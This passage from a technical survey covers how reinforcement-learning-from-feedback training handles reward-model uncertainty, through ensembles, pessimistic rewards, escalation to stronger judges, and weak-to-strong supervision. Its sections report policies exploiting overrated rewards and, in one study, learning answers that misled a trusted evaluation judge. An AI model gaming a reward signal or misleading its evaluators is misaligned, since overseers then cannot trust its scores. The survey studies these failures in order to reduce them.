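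$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. For a bell curve, every term after the second is zero, so the average minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ is exact. Coste and colleagues' third rule has the same form, but developers choose the number that multiplies the variance.

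The approximation works poorly for B because B's scores do not look like a bell curve. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives B a reward of −17, although no reward model scored it below −1. The exact formula never gives a reward below the lowest score, but with a small ensemble the reward can be too high. Suppose one in five of the reward models that developers could have trained would score B at −1, and the rest at 4. About a third of all five-member ensembles would then contain no model that scores B at −1, and B would get a reward of 4. Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation for ensembles of the usual size, because it is hard to estimate more than a distribution's average and variance from a few scores. As the table shows, that advice is risky when $\beta$ is small compared with the spread of the scores.

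### How strong the pessimism should be

The KL penalty on the policy also has a strength $\beta$, and for simplicity Hahami and colleagues use the same number for both. The policy's $\beta$ limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, while the adversary's $\beta$ limits how far the adversary can move from the reward model's beliefs. Developers could multiply the adversary's $\beta$ by any constant to make the reward more or less pessimistic.

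Using one number for both penalties makes some sense, because a small $\beta$ weakens the KL penalty, which lets the policy move further toward unfamiliar outputs, and also strengthens the variance penalty. But the resulting variance penalty is far stronger than what has worked in practice. Coste and colleagues got good results by multiplying the variance by 0.1 or 0.5, and their best runs with an uncertainty penalty used a KL penalty of 0.01. At that KL penalty, the shared $\beta$ would multiply the variance by 50. Hahami and colleagues support their default with theory but no training runs, so it remains untested.

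Pessimism, however strong, affects only the choice between answers to the same question. If a reward model is equally unsure about all 16 answers to a topology question, a variance penalty lowers their rewards by the same amount, and GRPO cancels this change. Developers who want the policy to learn less from such questions have to reduce the weight of those questions in training separately.

### Ensembles trained on noisy labels

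Coste and colleagues repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, using ensembles of reward models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled 46,000 pairs of answers. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. They then used these models to improve a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

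When reward models of 44 million parameters were trained on noisy labels, choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble gave a final true reward about 75% higher than choosing with a single reward model. Without noise, the improvement was about 30%. These percentages depend on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary for a Bradley–Terry model, so win rates (how often an ensemble's answers beat those of a single reward model) are easier to interpret. The table gives win rates for the smallest and largest reward models, both trained on noisy labels.

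| Reward model size (parameters) | Rule | Best-of-$n$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Average | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million | Average minus half the variance | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Average | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Average minus half the variance | 73.8% | 63.1% |

In best-of-$n$ sampling, most of the benefit came from averaging the reward models' scores, though averaging alone still led to some overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the variance penalty added 7 to 8 points. PPO can move the policy toward answers that one faulty reward model overrates. This showed in the disagreement between the reward models, which grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the average, but to only about 1.2 times with a variance penalty.

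Pessimism, meaning taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance, reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not stop it without a KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement. Four or five reward models were enough, since results improved from three to four but hardly at all from four to five.

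Penalising disagreement between reward models helped Coste and colleagues more than it helped Eisenstein and colleagues two months later. The kind of label error may explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues' wrong labels were random, so they did not bias the reward models towards any particular kind of bad answer. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on people's preferences, from which all the models learned to favour some of the same kinds of bad answer.

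### Doubting the policy as a whole

Penalising each answer for its own uncertainty can be more cautious than the evidence justifies. Suppose a reward model is uncertain whether people like formal language, so each point of formality could add anything from −1 to +1 to the reward. One answer has a formality score of +1 and another has −1. Penalising each answer separately takes 1 point from both, although no single value of formality would lower both rewards. If a policy writes the two answers equally often, the effects of formality cancel, so its average reward is the same whatever formality is worth.

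Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid this extra caution by letting the adversary choose one reward function for all of the policy's answers. They keep the reward model's embeddings fixed and let the adversary change only the weights of its last layer, within a region that should contain the true weights. They also compare the policy with a set of reference answers, such as good answers written by people. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers. The adversary can then lower the policy's advantage over the references by at most

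$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},$$

where $M$ summarises the embeddings in the training data and $b$ sets the size of the region. This is similar to the uncertainty from a Bayesian last layer, but it applies to the policy's average answer. Features that the policy's answers share with the references cancel out, however unsure the reward model is about them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method, called AdvPO, on general conversations (Anthropic's HH dataset) and on summaries of Reddit posts, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the outputs. The table shows the first method's win rate minus its loss rate.

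| Comparison | Conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer, against PPO | +6.5 | +20 |
| AdvPO, against PPO | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO, against the penalty on each answer | +11.5 | +37 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference answers | +10 | +16 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference answers | +6 | +57 |

The comparison with PPO alone overstates AdvPO's advantage on summaries. AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16 once PPO also had the reference answers, so much of the gain probably came from having good summaries to compare with. On conversations, where the quality of the reference answers varied, the lead hardly changed. On both tasks, taking account of uncertainty improved the policy, and doing so for the policy as a whole improved it further.

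In a separate test with a 13-billion-parameter model as the true reward, Zhang and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimate also rose steadily as the proxy reward moved away from the true one during PPO. An ensemble of three smaller reward models, with about the same total size, did not show this steady increase on summaries.

### Combining a typical score with the lowest

Training only on the lowest score can make a policy so cautious that it hardly improves. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, therefore train on a weighted combination,

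$$w\cdot(\text{typical reward})+(1-w)\cdot(\text{lowest reward}).$$

The reward model has five heads, and each outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The typical reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and the lowest reward comes from the most pessimistic head.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO and measured its accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic and reading. After 200 steps, the policies trained with $w=0.4$ and $w=0.6$ were 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points more accurate on average than one trained on the typical reward alone. After 800 steps, the differences were 2.4 and 2.0 points. By then, training on the typical reward alone had made the policy worse on some tests, including one of school mathematics. The results mainly show that the combined reward did less damage to these abilities. The tests do not measure how much people like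 the answers, which is what the reward model had learned to predict.

Yan and colleagues also compared training on the lowest of the five scores with training on the highest. Training on the lowest gave better results on 12 of 16 tests. Learning was slower at first on some tests, but the policy kept improving, whereas the policy trained on the highest score eventually declined. Their explanation is that most questions have many good answers. If a low score steers the policy away from one good answer, the policy can still find another, but an overrated bad answer can draw the policy toward it.

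Yan and colleagues also simulated a complete failure of the reward model by replacing each head's score with random noise. Training on a single random score damaged the policy most, training on the lowest of five damaged it less, and training on a constant reward damaged it least. They point out that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards. For five independent scores from a bell curve, it reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.67, but averaging them would reduce it to 0.45. This test therefore doesn't favor the minimum over the average. Their runs with the real reward model are better evidence for the minimum, because the average did worse in them and policies trained on it also tended to decline after about 800 steps.

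### A single averaged or pessimistic reward model

All the ensemble methods require several scores for each answer. *WARM* (Ramé et al., 2024) instead averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. If the reward models differ only in a linear last layer, the merged model's score is exactly the average of their scores. This is not guaranteed when other layers also differ.

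Hahami and colleagues describe weight averaging as giving up the distribution of scores in return for robustness. In the example above, the merged model might give B a score of 3 without showing that one of the original models gave it −1. Weight averaging can reduce errors that differ between reward models, but it removes the disagreement that a pessimistic rule relies on.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic, without first estimating its uncertainty. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps. A fixed policy writes several answers to a question, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Training then lowers that answer's score compared with a reference answer, while also keeping the reward model's predictions close to the human preferences in the data. In symbols, the method,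 called PET, minimises

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}})-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]}_{\text{lead of the chosen answer}}+\;c\cdot\underbrace{L(r)}_{\text{error on the comparisons}},$$

where $y_{\text{best}}$ is the highest-scoring answer under the current reward model. A larger $c$ makes the reward model less pessimistic.

If an answer scores highly because of a feature that never occurs in the comparisons, PET can lower its score without making any prediction worse. If the answer has the same strengths as the answers people preferred, lowering its score increases the error $L(r)$, which limits the reduction. The error term also makes PET less likely to correct consistent mistakes in the labels, because a reward model that corrected them would fit the comparisons less well.

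On Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ sampling with an ordinary reward model beat summaries written by people 32.0% of the time, and PET raised this to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO against the pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the starting policy but still did about as well as DPO and two more recent methods, or better. This suggests that a KL penalty can rule out good policies merely because they differ from the starting policy. But their proven guarantee covers only policies whose answers are well represented in the data, so an entirely new kind of answer may not be scored fairly.

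These experiments date from 2023 to 2025 and used policies with at most 8 billion parameters. Their tasks were mostly conversation and summarisation, which leave a policy less room for new kinds of answers than mathematical research would.

### When uncertainty raises the reward

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula. They introduce an event, "this answer is optimal", and assume that an answer with reward $r$ has a probability $e^{r/\beta}$ of being optimal, after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Taking the starting policy as the prior and updating on this event with Bayes' rule gives the usual KL-penalised optimum when the reward is known. When the reward is uncertain, the same calculation averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over its possible values, which gives an effective reward of

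$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

This is never lower than the average. For a normal distribution, it equals $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty adds as much as the pessimistic formula subtracts. At $\beta=1$, answer B gets 3.78.

The KL-penalised optimum weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so five reward models give each answer five weights. The optimistic formula takes their arithmetic mean, training on the average reward takes their geometric mean, and the pessimistic formula takes their harmonic mean, which small values dominate. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the policy starts out equally likely to write either. At $\beta=1$, the trained policy writes B 86% of the time under the optimistic formula, 73% under the average reward and 20% under the pessimistic formula.

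A developer who wants only the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, should use the average of the possible rewards, because the objective is linear in the reward. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't lead to optimism or pessimism. The optimism comes from the assumed probability of being optimal, and the pessimism from the imagined adversary.

The argument for pessimism therefore works only if the distribution itself is untrustworthy. If it were accurate, answers with an average of 3 would be worth 3 on average, even after training had selected them. An ensemble's average isn't reliable in this way, because training favors answers that the ensemble's members overrate. Pessimism can also be sensible when a bad answer does more harm than its score reflects, as with a program that deletes a user's files.

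But pessimism can also steer the policy away from good answers just because they are unfamiliar. Suppose A is a routine partial proof, and B is a correct proof by an unusual method that one of the five reward models wrongly scores low. Using either the pessimistic formula at $\beta=1$ or the lowest score as the reward would steer the policy toward A.

### Keeping several kinds of answer

Sometimes reward models disagree because people want different things, and then taking the lowest score can produce an answer that nobody wants. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write integers under two opposite rewards. One gave +1 if all the integers had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if none did. The other reversed these scores. Both gave 0 to a mixture.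 The average reward is 0 for every answer, so ordinary training gives the model nothing to learn from. The lowest reward is −1 for either consistent answer and 0 for a mixture, so a policy trained on the lowest reward would write a mixture.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose training the policy to produce a set of answers that includes a good one for each plausible reward function. Their method, ROSA, samples $n$ answers to a question, finds the highest reward in the set under each reward function, and averages these maxima:

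$$J=\mathbb{E}_{R}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_i R(x,y_i)\Big].$$

Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions, one giving 1 only to answer C and the other giving 1 only to answer D. The policy writes C with probability $q$ and D otherwise. If it samples one answer, the expected reward is 0.5 for every $q$, so ordinary training does not reward keeping both answers. If it samples two, $J=1-\tfrac12\big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big]$. $J$ is 0.5 if the policy always writes the same answer and 0.75 if it writes each half the time, so training with ROSA keeps both.

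This variety can lower the expected reward for a user who sees only one answer when one reward function is more likely. If the one favouring C has a probability of 80%, the optimum for $n=2$ is to write C 80% of the time. A user who sees one answer then gets an expected reward of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, compared with 0.8 from a policy that always writes C. A user who sees two answers and can recognise the better one gets 0.84, again compared with 0.8. The gain therefore depends on a person or program choosing between the answers. The optimum also changes with the size of the set, and for $n=8$ it is to write C only 55% of the time.

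In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which gave a reward of 1 to correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy.

Another experiment used eight unreliable judges. Each judge had a target answer to every problem and gave a reward of 1 to responses that matched it. In different runs, six, three or one of the eight targets were correct, and the policy had no information about which. ROSA gave higher accuracy than training on the average reward, the lowest reward, or the average minus the standard deviation. When allowed several attempts, policies trained with ROSA also solved more problems from AIME 2025, a competition they had not trained on.

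This was an especially hard test for pessimism. The judges never all had the same target, so no response could satisfy all eight, and the lowest reward was always 0, which gave no training signal. Subtracting the standard deviation can be worse, because it can rank a correct response below one that matches no judge's target. If three of the eight judges are right, a correct response has an average reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so its pessimistic reward is −0.11, while a response that matches no judge's target gets 0.

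The comparison with the average reward is fairer, and it shows that ROSA can help even when only one answer is right. A policy that spreads probability over several candidates is less likely to settle on a wrong one early. But the method does not identify which judges are correct. If most of the targets were the same plausible mistake, ROSA would give that mistake most of the probability.

### When each approach fits

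Pessimism is suited to training against a fixed reward model when nobody will check the answers before people rely on them. It works best when the reward models make different mistakes and so give different scores to the same answer, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. With a strong KL penalty or a short training run, averaging the scores may work just as well, because the policy has little chance to find answers that one model scores too highly.

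ROSA suits questions with several acceptable answers, or cases where someone will compare the policy's answers. It is a poor fit when a user will see only one answer and some of the candidates could do harm, because it is designed to keep answers that only a minority of the reward functions favour.

Optimism makes sense when someone will check the uncertain answers and use the results to improve the reward model. If B turns out to be bad, the developers have used only one check and have learned which of the five reward models scored B accurately. A pessimistic policy, by contrast, rarely writes B, so if people label only what the policy writes, they will seldom see B, and the reward models' scores for it will continue to differ.

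## Asking for better feedback where the reward model is unsure

Pessimism and optimism both use the scores that a reward model already gives. If someone can check a doubtful answer, developers can replace its score instead. They score every answer with a cheap reward model or rule-based checker, then pass the doubtful cases on, a step called escalation, to a slower, more trustworthy judge, such as a specialist or a larger language model that reasons before it decides.

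### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a score has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong score does damage $L$, and a check costs $c$. If the judge is always right, a check prevents an average loss of $pL$, so it is worth making when

$$pL>c.$$

Suppose a check costs 30 dollars and a wrong score does 100 dollars of damage. If the score has a 10% chance of being wrong, the check prevents 10 dollars of damage on average, which is less than it costs. At 40%, it prevents 40 dollars of damage and is worth making. If the answer is a program that could delete a user's files and the damage is 10,000 dollars, a 1% chance is enough to justify the check.

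Judges also make mistakes, and if the judge is wrong with probability $e$, a check saves only $(p-e)L$. At 40% doubt and $e=15\%$, the saving on the 100-dollar case falls to 25 dollars, which no longer covers the cost of the check.

The damage a wrong score does during training is hard to estimate because it depends on how far the score would move the policy. The simplest systems don't estimate it and ask for better feedback on every case above a fixed level of uncertainty.

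### Escalating uncertain comparisons

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a system of this kind. Their reward model, which they fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons, reads a question together with two answers and predicts the gap between their rewards, which is all that human comparisons determine. They compute its uncertainty about the gap with a relative of the Bayesian last layer:

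$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is a transformed embedding of the pair, $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training comparisons cover well, and $\lambda$ is 10. The value is close to 1 for a familiar kind of pair and grows for unfamiliar ones. It measures only epistemic uncertainty, so real ties between answers of a familiar kind stay with the reward model.

Pairs with uncertainty above a chosen threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which picks a winner or declares a tie. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons in which an answer's style often misleads reward models. In the random columns, R1 judged the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

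| Pairs escalated | All pairs, most uncertain | All pairs, random | Hard pairs, most uncertain | Hard pairs, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Sending R1 the most uncertain 44% of pairs brought 69% of the possible gain, compared with 45% when the same share was chosen at random.

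Counting calls to R1 slightly overstates the advantage of choosing pairs by uncertainty, because R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending R1 the most uncertain 24% of pairs took about nine minutes, as did sending it a random 43%, but choosing by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy (90.6% against 89.1%).

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, so it needs only the differences between rewards. The policy generated four answers, which form six pairs, for each of 19,456 questions. Other language models judged the trained policies on three tests of open-ended requests.

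| Pairs escalated | Arena-Hard (win rate) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| 18.3%, most uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

The effect on the policy is small, and the rise from 28.1% to 29.8% on Arena-Hard could be chance, since the confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way. Random escalation at 6.4% did worse on that test than no escalation, although R1 is the more accurate judge. This suggests that scores differ by a point or two between training runs regardless of escalation. The evidence that uncertainty predicts wrong rankings is much stronger than the evidence that correcting them improves the policy.

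R1's judgments were also used only to compute the policy's rewards. The reward model wasn't trained on them, so it would have to escalate the same kinds of pair again. Xu and colleagues suggest retraining it on the escalated pairs as a next step.

### Doubts that matter to the policy

A fixed threshold treats equally uncertain reward predictions alike. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) prove a bound that shows which uncertain predictions affect the trained policy. They consider an agent with a fixed record of states and actions but no rewards. Developers can obtain the true reward for a few entries, fit a reward model to those, use it to estimate the remaining rewards, and train a policy on the completed record.

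The reward model is pessimistic. With high probability, its estimates are never above the true reward and at most $2\alpha\sigma$ below it, where $\sigma$ is its uncertainty about a state and action, and $\alpha$ is a constant for the whole model. Let $V(\pi)$ be the total true reward that a policy collects, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the trained policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

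$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Gamma+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\sigma^2\big]}.$$

$\Gamma$ depends on the recorded states and actions, which labels cannot change. The average under the root covers only the states that the best policy visits, because the reward model is pessimistic. It overrates nothing, so it can mislead training only by underrating the best policy in the states that policy visits.

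Suppose the uncertainty is 0.9 in a remote corner of a maze, where the best policy spends 1% of its time, and 0.5 in a corridor where it spends 40%. The corner contributes $0.01\times0.81\approx0.008$ to the average squared uncertainty, and the corridor contributes $0.4\times0.25=0.1$. Labels in the corridor can help far more, although the uncertainty is higher in the corner.

Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy will visit, so Zhang and colleagues use the policy trained so far to estimate how likely each state is to lead to those that currently look most valuable. Their method, SURE, multiplies this estimate by $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, requests a label for the state with the highest score, retrains and repeats. The table shows the share of states that needed a label before the policy reached 95% of the performance it gets with every reward known.

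| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing what to label by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random. Choosing by reachability alone can also fail, because when the reward model is still poor, the states that look valuable may be the wrong ones, and the labels concentrate around them.

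These were simulations in which the learner could request exact rewards, and the proof assumes that rewards and transitions between states are linear in known features. For a language model, the counterpart of a state that the best policy visits would be an answer that a well-trained policy is likely to write. A reward model may be very unsure about rambling answers in the wrong language, but checking them would teach the policy little if it has already stopped writing them.

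### Rechecking what a verifier rejects

A rule-based checker gives no uncertainty estimate, but the kind of error it usually makes can show where better feedback is needed. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, so most of the doubt is about its rejections. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from Xu and colleagues, therefore runs only when the checker has rejected an answer. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 answers, half of which larger models had judged correct. It adds about 6% to training time, while a version that reasoned before deciding was too slow.

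Rechecking matters most on hard questions. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct answer in the group for about 50% of questions, but larger models found none for only 35%. For the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem but learned nothing from it because the checker missed the correct answer.

With Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV helped mainly on 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to check, raising accuracy from 58.6% to 68.7%. The other three mathematics scores changed by little more than a point, and one of them fell. The training questions were also ones on which the checker had made mistakes, so the gain on an ordinary set may be smaller.

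TinyV rechecks only rejected answers, so it can't catch false positives. Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong answers, so developers using them would have to recheck the passes instead. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses a process reward model only when every answer in a group fails. Under this method, the policy did not learn to exploit the process reward model, although it had when that model supplied the reward throughout.

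### Reference answers for a fifth of the questions

When there are no reference answers, the policy can supply its own by answering each question several times and treating the most common answer as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that this works at first and then collapses. When the most common answer is wrong, the policy is still rewarded for it and gives it more often, and wrong answers become the most common on more questions. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the questions whose most common answer was wrong.

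They then allowed themselves true reference answers for 20% of the questions. Choosing the questions on which the policy's answers disagree most is the obvious approach, but it can fail. For example, seven of eight answers to one question might agree on a wrong result while the eighth is right, and the eight answers to another question might be split among several wrong results. The second question has more disagreement, but a reference answer would only set its advantages to zero. On the first question, a reference answer would reverse every advantage, because training had been rewarding the seven wrong answers and penalizing the right one.

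Wang and colleagues measure this as the distance between the advantages under the true answer, $A$, and under the majority answer, $\tilde A$:

$$\text{gap}=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2.$$

It is 5.7 for the confident group, which is the largest possible value for eight answers, and 2.8 for the split group. It is zero when the majority is right.

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the method, CARE, predicts it. Two small networks learn from the reference answers collected so far, using features such as the lengths of the answers and how the votes split. One network estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other estimates how many of the minority answers are right. CARE uses the majority answer on the most reliable questions, requests reference answers where the predicted gap is largest, and drops the remaining questions. The table gives average scores on six mathematics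 benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Reference answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, most disagreement | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels and labels chosen by disagreement did about as well as no labels at all, and those runs still collapsed. Targeting was only part of the reason CARE did better, so Gupta and Joshi give it too much credit when they summarise the result as targeted labels preventing collapse and random ones failing to. CARE beat even the selection that used the true gap, which CARE can only approximate. The main difference is that CARE drops doubtful questions, while the other methods train on their majority answers. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on the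 labelled questions, all of them improved, though CARE still beat most of them. Targeting did help, since CARE did worse when the questions to label were picked at random from the doubtful ones.

A program can sometimes do the checking. Gupta and Joshi report that training on majority answers that had passed a proof check in Lean worked almost as well as training on true answers. For one model, the average scores on nine benchmarks were 35.4 with the checked answers and 35.6 with the true ones. Even a tool-based verifier improved results when it adjusted the weight of each vote, although only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. The same verifier made results worse when it decided which votes to count.

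### When escalation cannot help

Escalating uncertain pairs to a stronger judge doesn't correct the pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly with low uncertainty. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, accuracy was 65.3% when R1 judged only the most uncertain pairs and 78.9% when it judged all of them. R1 judged the escalated pairs in both cases, so the difference comes from the pairs left to the reward model. The reward model must have ranked at least 13.6% of the hard pairs wrongly while its uncertainty was below the escalation threshold.

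Training could make this worse, because if the judge corrects only the overrated answers that look unfamiliar, the policy can still get high rewards from familiar-looking ones. Checks that ignore the uncertainty estimate avoid this problem. Egashira and colleagues, for example, used a perfect verifier at fixed intervals. Developers could also send the judge a random sample of cases where the reward model is confident. A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes 60 checks if the model is wrong in 5% of those cases, and about 300 if it is wrong in 1%.

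Escalation also helps only if the judge is better than the reward model on the escalated cases. A judge that makes the same mistakes takes extra resources without improving the feedback. Policies can also learn to fool a stronger judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also misled the more trusted judge the researchers used for evaluation.

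For work beyond human ability, there may be no better judge. If there isn't one, $e$ in the formula above is as large as $p$, and no stakes are high enough to justify a check. *Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, lists methods meant to get more out of limited human judgment, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. It says researchers still need evidence on when these methods work and whether an adversary could exploit the errors that remain.

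### Abstaining

If nobody can judge a case well enough, the system can abstain. A deployed model can do this by not answering. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for no answer, abstaining has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of error is above 10%. In training, a grader can abstain by leaving a question out, as CARE does.

UK AISI points out that abstention removes the hard cases from training. If a grader sets aside every proof it can't follow, the policy learns only from the easy ones, and the overseer learns nothing about how the policy behaves on the rest. Abstention also relies on the same uncertainty estimate as escalation, so it misses confident errors too.

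One goal of the agenda is to find methods that let a system decline unsafe or doubtful cases while limiting the total loss to the people it serves and letting the overseer learn as much as possible. One proposal is "selective debate", in which the judge would rule on only some questions. UK AISI knows of no earlier work on whether an oversight method can abstain in this way and still guarantee a limit on the loss.

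## How well strong reward models learn from weak labels

When no better judge is available, developers have to train a reward model on a weaker supervisor's labels. The reward model may still be more accurate than those labels. Burns and colleagues measured this gain in accuracy on three kinds of task and found it was smallest on reward modelling.

### Three tasks and one family of models

The experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The models were given three kinds of task. The first was to answer yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 public datasets on subjects such as science, ethics and the mood of a text. The second was to find the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was to predict which of two answers a person had preferred, using OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward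 models.

For each task, the supervisor was trained on the correct labels for half of the training data and then labelled the other half for the student. Its labels for the language questions and the comparisons were probabilities, so an answer it rated slightly more likely than not might be labelled 0.55 instead of 1. In chess, the label was the move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability.

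The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR) when the student trained on these labels with no special method.

| Task | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
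| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but a very weak supervisor is easy to beat. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by using models of intermediate sizes, each labelling puzzles for the next larger one. The same method brought only small gains on the language questions and none in reward modelling.

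### Why reward modelling lagged behind

In reward modelling, the "correct" labels are people's choices, so PGR measures how well the student recovers human preferences, not the true reward. A student that judged answers better than the labellers would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

Part of the problem was that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on human preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the comparisons. It could not have been memorising repeated examples, so it must have been learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a developer relying on weak labels would not have.

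Another method needs no correct labels. Before training the student on the weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of both good and bad answers in the comparison data, without indicating which ones people preferred. This is meant to make the differences between answers more prominent in the model's features. The extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model also received it. Combined with stopping at the best moment, it brought PGR to between 30% and 40%.

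Some of that gain may come from leakage. People or stronger models wrote some of the answers, so the student could have learned from them what good answers look like. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the test with answers from weaker models only. They also leave open why plain training worked so much better on language questions than on preferences.

### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

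To discourage the student from copying wrong labels, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own answers:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for comparing a predicted probability with a target. The two terms together have the same effect as one cross-entropy term with the target $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$.

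Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.2 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.9. Plain training would pull the student toward 0.2. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target becomes $0.25\times0.2+0.75\times1=0.8$, so the student still rates the statement as probably true, with slightly less confidence.

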